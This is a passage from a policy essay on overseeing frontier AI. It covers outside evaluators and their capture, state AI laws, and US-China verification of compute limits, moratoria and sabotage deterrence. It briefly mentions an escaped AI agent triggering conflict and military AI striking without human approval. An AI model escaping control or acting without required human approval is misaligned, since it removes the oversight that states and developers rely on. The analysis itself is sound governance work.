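The state fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine would by itself deter only a breach worth less than that, even if detection were certain. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the EU's maximum fine is €300 million, which would deter a breach worth up to €30 million if there were a 10% chance of detection. The American laws may work mainly through publicity and lawsuits. SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and an official finding that a company had lied could cost it far more than the fine.

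Both state laws also rely on the companies' own assessments, and neither requires an outside audit. An official who receives a three-page summary cannot tell whether the tests behind it were thorough. Embedded evaluators could provide that outside check, and the laws could attach consequences to their findings.

Congress could override the state laws. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticised a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have displaced so much state law that Mowshowitz was unsure it was better than nothing. Amodei was more favourable to the states in November, when he wanted a federal law to be mainly a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas, as quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He also argued that complying with such a law should not shield a company from liability for harm it causes through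 carelessness.

### Cost, capture and leakage

A leading developer can easily afford an outside assessment like METR's in November, though companies may object to the expense. That assessment took two and a half people about 11 weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work, not counting the time of Anthropic's staff. Permanent evaluation of every aspect of a company would need far more. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years.

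Small developers could not afford such sums, but California and New York impose their main duties only on large ones. The shortage of qualified people may be a harder problem. An evaluator has to understand how the most advanced models work, and most people who do could earn more by building them.

A more serious objection is that evaluators may be captured by the companies they evaluate. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to restrain it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would often have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time.

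Three times in 2026, METR published unwelcome conclusions about Anthropic's risk reports, which would be unlikely if the companies it evaluates had completely captured it. But a friendly evaluator might still soften its judgements about evidence that readers cannot see. A company's power to end an evaluator's access is also a limited threat, because expelling METR would be a public warning sign. A company could refuse particular requests more quietly, so it would help if evaluators published how many were refused.

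Evaluators' financial interests create a similar problem. METR avoids taking fees from the companies it evaluates, but it uses tokens they provide. Accenture helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in their confidence in the technology. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it, but acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding them. If all large developers paid a levy into a fund distributed by an independent body, it would be harder for any one company to punish a critical evaluator. That body would also need protection from capture.

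Sharing training methods with outside evaluators makes Anthropic more transparent but creates a security risk, because evaluators could reveal the methods by accident or have them stolen. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes two incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security.

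Evaluators can reduce this danger by working on the company's own equipment and taking away only their conclusions, as METR's embedded staff may be able to do. The November assessment also shows that they can learn a good deal from records and interviews without handling an unreleased model. But the public then receives mostly a judgement and has to trust whoever made it. A second evaluator with the same access could examine the redacted evidence and say whether it agreed, giving readers an independent check without revealing the evidence to Anthropic's rivals.

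## Pledges between states about AI

Anthropic can give METR's staff workspace and company equipment. The American government is very unlikely to offer Chinese officials the same access to Anthropic, or to get such access to a Chinese lab. Two governments that want to promise each other restraint must therefore rely on what they can see from outside and whatever narrower access they can negotiate.

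### What one state can see of another's AI

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which need a large building and a lot of electricity and cooling. A rival can photograph the site from space and estimate its power supply. Few companies make the chips, so the rival can also roughly estimate how many a country has bought. In *Proving the Negative*, an article for the security website War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) therefore considers computing power the easiest thing for states to monitor.

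The work done inside a data centre is much harder to see than the building itself. The same chips can train a new model, run an old one for customers or analyse intelligence for the government, and the building looks the same in each case. A rival that has counted a lab's chips still does not know how good the lab's algorithms are, what its unreleased models can do or who is using them.

A rival state also cannot easily tell a company's secrets from its government's. Patell and Guest cite research that found Chinese military researchers consistently linked American state power to the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. An American company's internal model could therefore alarm Beijing even if the US government had never used it.

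### Checking a limit on computing power

Daley considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China each declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. Both could keep developing AI, but neither would take the other by surprise.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The institute wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and would approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The limit is low enough that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, exceeded it about four times over.

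Their draft combines five kinds of check, each with its own gaps.

| Check | What it would detect | What it would miss | What is still lacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Missing chips and large secret purchases | Chips that a state hid before the count began | A reliable count of chips already sold |
| Checks on computing workloads | A forbidden training run on declared chips | Anything on undeclared chips | Tamper-resistant monitoring that a hostile state cannot defeat |
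| Inspections | Tampering and undeclared equipment at a known site | Sites that nobody suspects | Access rules that protect unrelated secrets |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Secret research that leaves few physical traces | A small, loyal team | Protection that a rival state's researchers would trust |
| National intelligence | Secret sites and unusual power use | Small or well-disguised projects | A way to share evidence without exposing its source |

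Undeclared sites are the weakest point. Scher and colleagues propose barring anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. At half their rated speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, but only about a week to pass the lower threshold of 10²². A hidden site with 1,600 of them could reach 10²⁴ in a week. The chips would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices, and the site would draw two or three megawatts, an amount a factory could easily disguise. The largest training runs need far more equipment and would be much harder to hide.

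The threshold also becomes looser over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after three years a permitted training run could achieve what once took 27 times as much computing. They therefore also want to ban research into better algorithms. They think the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Inspectors would look for unfamiliar methods in the training runs they monitor, as evidence of secret research. But as AI takes over more of the research, there will be fewer people to interview or to blow the whistle.

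Checks on workloads depend on immature technology. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to the chips at first, because remote checks are at an early stage and an owner could decline to install the software. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that chips with flexible built-in limits could take "several years" to develop.

Even perfect checks on computing would not measure what a model can do. Daley points out that some models become more capable when they use more computing to answer a question, without any new training. Computing limits therefore suit a pacing pledge better than a threshold pledge, which still requires model testing by someone the rival trusts.

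### How far the arms-control comparison goes

Early in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests. Daley uses this episode to argue that instruments cannot determine how much verification is enough, because governments have to decide how much doubt they will accept.

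Opponents of an agreement can exploit that doubt. In the test-ban debate, they stressed that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was possible, but supporters replied that it would be difficult and risky. In a debate about AI, opponents could use the example of the hidden site with 1,600 chips in the same way.

Daley expects fear of spying and doubt about compliance to reinforce each other. A state that fears spying restricts what monitors can see, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Sceptics in the rival state then demand closer monitoring, which increases the fear of spying. AI makes this worse because it can extract secrets from harmless-looking data. For example, a series of reports on chip use might let a rival work out how often a lab runs experiments. The rival could also store the reports and analyse them later with a better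 model. The trade-off that Coe and Vaynman identified may therefore become more severe during an agreement.

Daley's remedy is "filterability", meaning that the inspected state can check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley says it is still conjecture that this would work against a determined state.

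Daley's account of this cycle is plausible, but past negotiators have sometimes escaped it. The INF Treaty's negotiators did so by agreeing to monitor only one factory on each side closely and accepting that some cheating might go undetected. AI negotiators could similarly agree to monitor only the largest data centres.

The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in more basic ways. Some nuclear agreements worked partly because each side accepted that it could not escape the other's weapons. A state that expects AI to give it a lasting monopoly has no such reason to hold back, or even to warn its rival. Daley concedes that monitoring cannot create a shared interest in restraint.

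A fixed amount of computing produces more capability every year, whereas a missile silo provides about the same capability from one year to the next. Inspectors can watch a crew crush a missile, but a state that has trained a forbidden model can copy it before they arrive, so monitoring has to catch the training run while it is under way. Daley recommends that the two countries start testing their monitoring methods together now, in short cycles, because scientists took two decades to develop the system for verifying a complete nuclear test ban.

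### When self-interest favours a moratorium

States may need less verification if both would rather pause than race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) analyses when both would prefer to pause. In its model, two states each choose once between racing towards superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. A state that pauses can still win later, but if an evenly matched rival races, its chance falls from 50% to 18% in the main case. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which would harm both states, while a winner that paused has no such risk.

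Winning safely is worth 1. If its rival wins safely, a state gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Losing control costs each state C. For two equally capable states, pausing is the best reply to a rival that pauses if

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B)) ÷ 2(1 − s) − 1

and it is the best reply even to a rival that races if

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1) ÷ 2(1 − s) − 1

Here s is the chance that a racing winner stays in control, which is 85%, and B is (1 − s)/σ, where σ measures how uncertain the race is. The table gives the results for the three cases that Roussel and colleagues illustrate.

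| Case | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Loser gets nothing, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser gets nothing, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser gets 30% of the prize, low uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two figures, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria, because each state wants to do whatever the other does.

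The model gives states no way to see whether a rival is complying, and because each state chooses only once, neither can respond to cheating. Above the higher figure this hardly matters, because a state would pause even if it knew that its rival was racing in secret.

In the middle range, a state has to believe that its rival is really pausing. The model does not explain where that belief would come from, but its formulas show how strong it must be. In the first case, if losing control is twice as bad as winning is good, a state should pause only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival is pausing too. That threshold falls to 48% if losing control is three times as bad, and to 20% if it is five times as bad. Fear of disaster can therefore partly replace verification. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of verification could make a moratorium unworkable even when it is in both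 states' interests.

A large lead makes agreement harder. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both states make the same choice. In the first case, if C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the weaker state races to overtake it. The weaker state joins the pause only if C is above 3.6, compared with 1.6 when the two states are equally strong.

Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order and the creation of government AI safety institutes. This is weak evidence that the people who would have to order a pause share that fear. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. Much of the polling comes from the Future of Life Institute,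 which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and employs two of the researchers.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on deterrence instead of pledges. They argue that if one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, perhaps with covert cyberattacks at first, and by bombing data centres as a last resort. Each state would hold back because it would expect any such attempt to fail. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

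A state can sabotage only a project it knows about and can find. Suppose a state would lose 100 if a rival's secret project succeeded. Sabotage would certainly stop the project, but the state would lose 30 to retaliation. It attacks if it thinks the chance that such a project exists is above 30%. If its estimate is 20%, it does nothing, and a real project goes ahead. If its estimate is 40%, it attacks, with a 60% chance of starting a conflict over a project that does not exist. Attacking the data centres it can see may not help, because the secret project may be somewhere else.

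The threat of attack also gives states a reason to hide their AI capabilities. Under a threshold pledge, a state that admits its model has crossed the threshold would be telling its rivals when to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making data centres more transparent to rivals, which would reduce mistakes. But Katzke and Futerman's argument about such attacks implies that inspectors would also learn where the most important targets were.

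A frontier AI project would still be hard to hide today because it needs so many chips and people. The threat of sabotage may therefore deter a crash programme in a new complex of giant data centres. It works less well against a project inside an ordinary commercial lab, where a rival can see the building but not what the company or its government intends to do with the next model. Sabotage may also only delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and carried on.

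### Promising not to exploit a lead

Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean a decision by the United States not to threaten other countries' survival, even if it had AI that made this easy. They think it is far from clear that AI will ever give a state such a decisive advantage, but if a rival feared this, it might start a war to prevent it.

In one model, a rival state must choose between fighting now and risking defeat later. Suppose it would lose 20 units of value by fighting now and 100 by being defeated later. It then fights if it thinks the chance of defeat is above 20%. If it is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, American leaders must persuade it that the chance they would abuse this advantage is no more than 20%. But suppose the rival sees only a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50% chance that the United States would get it if so.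 The chance of defeat is then a quarter of the chance of abuse, so the rival stays at peace even if it thinks abuse is up to 80% likely.

A sure lead also makes the power shift problem worse, because as a state becomes more powerful, it can gain more from breaking its promise and other states can do less to punish it.

Patell and Guest propose combining several measures:

- **Regular talks.** Diplomatic assurances are cheap talk, but repeated meetings can show whether a government's aims are changing.
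- **Rules for AI systems.** Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. This would be a weak guarantee, because anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo such training.
- **Limits on the president.** Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike. The wording would need care. A 2014 bill covered combat by members of the armed forces lasting more than a week, so it might not have covered a quick attack by machines.
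- **Chips held abroad.** The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could destroy them.

A stronger measure, called a foreclosure guarantee, would commit the United States to building only AI that could not, or would not, help it overpower other countries. Rivals would have to be sure that every American system they knew about met this standard, and that there were no secret ones. A single hidden model would make the guarantee worthless, so it may need the same intrusive checks as a limit on training.

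A rival that cannot see how advanced American AI is may be less sure that it faces a decisive advantage, and so need less reassurance. But it also cannot check the promises meant to reassure it. Opening secret programmes to more oversight might help, though Patell and Guest warn that this could suggest that new AI weapons were on the way.

If a state broke its promise of restraint by attacking, its rival would notice but might by then be too weak to respond. The promise therefore has to be credible before the state gains its advantage, while the rival can still choose to fight.

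### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China had little earlier diplomacy on AI to build on. They held a first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of government in Washington.

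Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start new talks on AI. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* quotes the analyst Paul Triolo, who expected the first meeting to seek agreement on basic terms, such as the definition of a frontier model. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the September talks as candid and constructive.

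After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still uses "AI".

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. A channel like this can still be useful when both sides share a goal, such as stopping an escaped AI agent from starting a conflict. It would shorten the detection lag only if each government had to report certain events, and even then a government could keep quiet about an incident the other had not noticed.

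On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the dialogue was under way. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

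Bessent left the pledge's scope unclear, referring at one point to "any military decisions" and at another to a "major military operation". He also did not say whether a human must approve each attack or only supervise the system. Unless the two governments settle these points, either could later choose the interpretation that suits it.

The agreement may still have some value, because each government has its own reasons to keep control of its weapons. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) quotes an American participant in unofficial talks between the two countries, who said the talks proceed from "mutual interest", not mutual trust. But a military in a fast-moving war might be tempted to let its AI act alone. This would be a hidden action, because an enemy under attack cannot tell whether a person approved the strike. A government could keep secure records of each approval, but showing them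 to its rival would reveal how it commands its forces.
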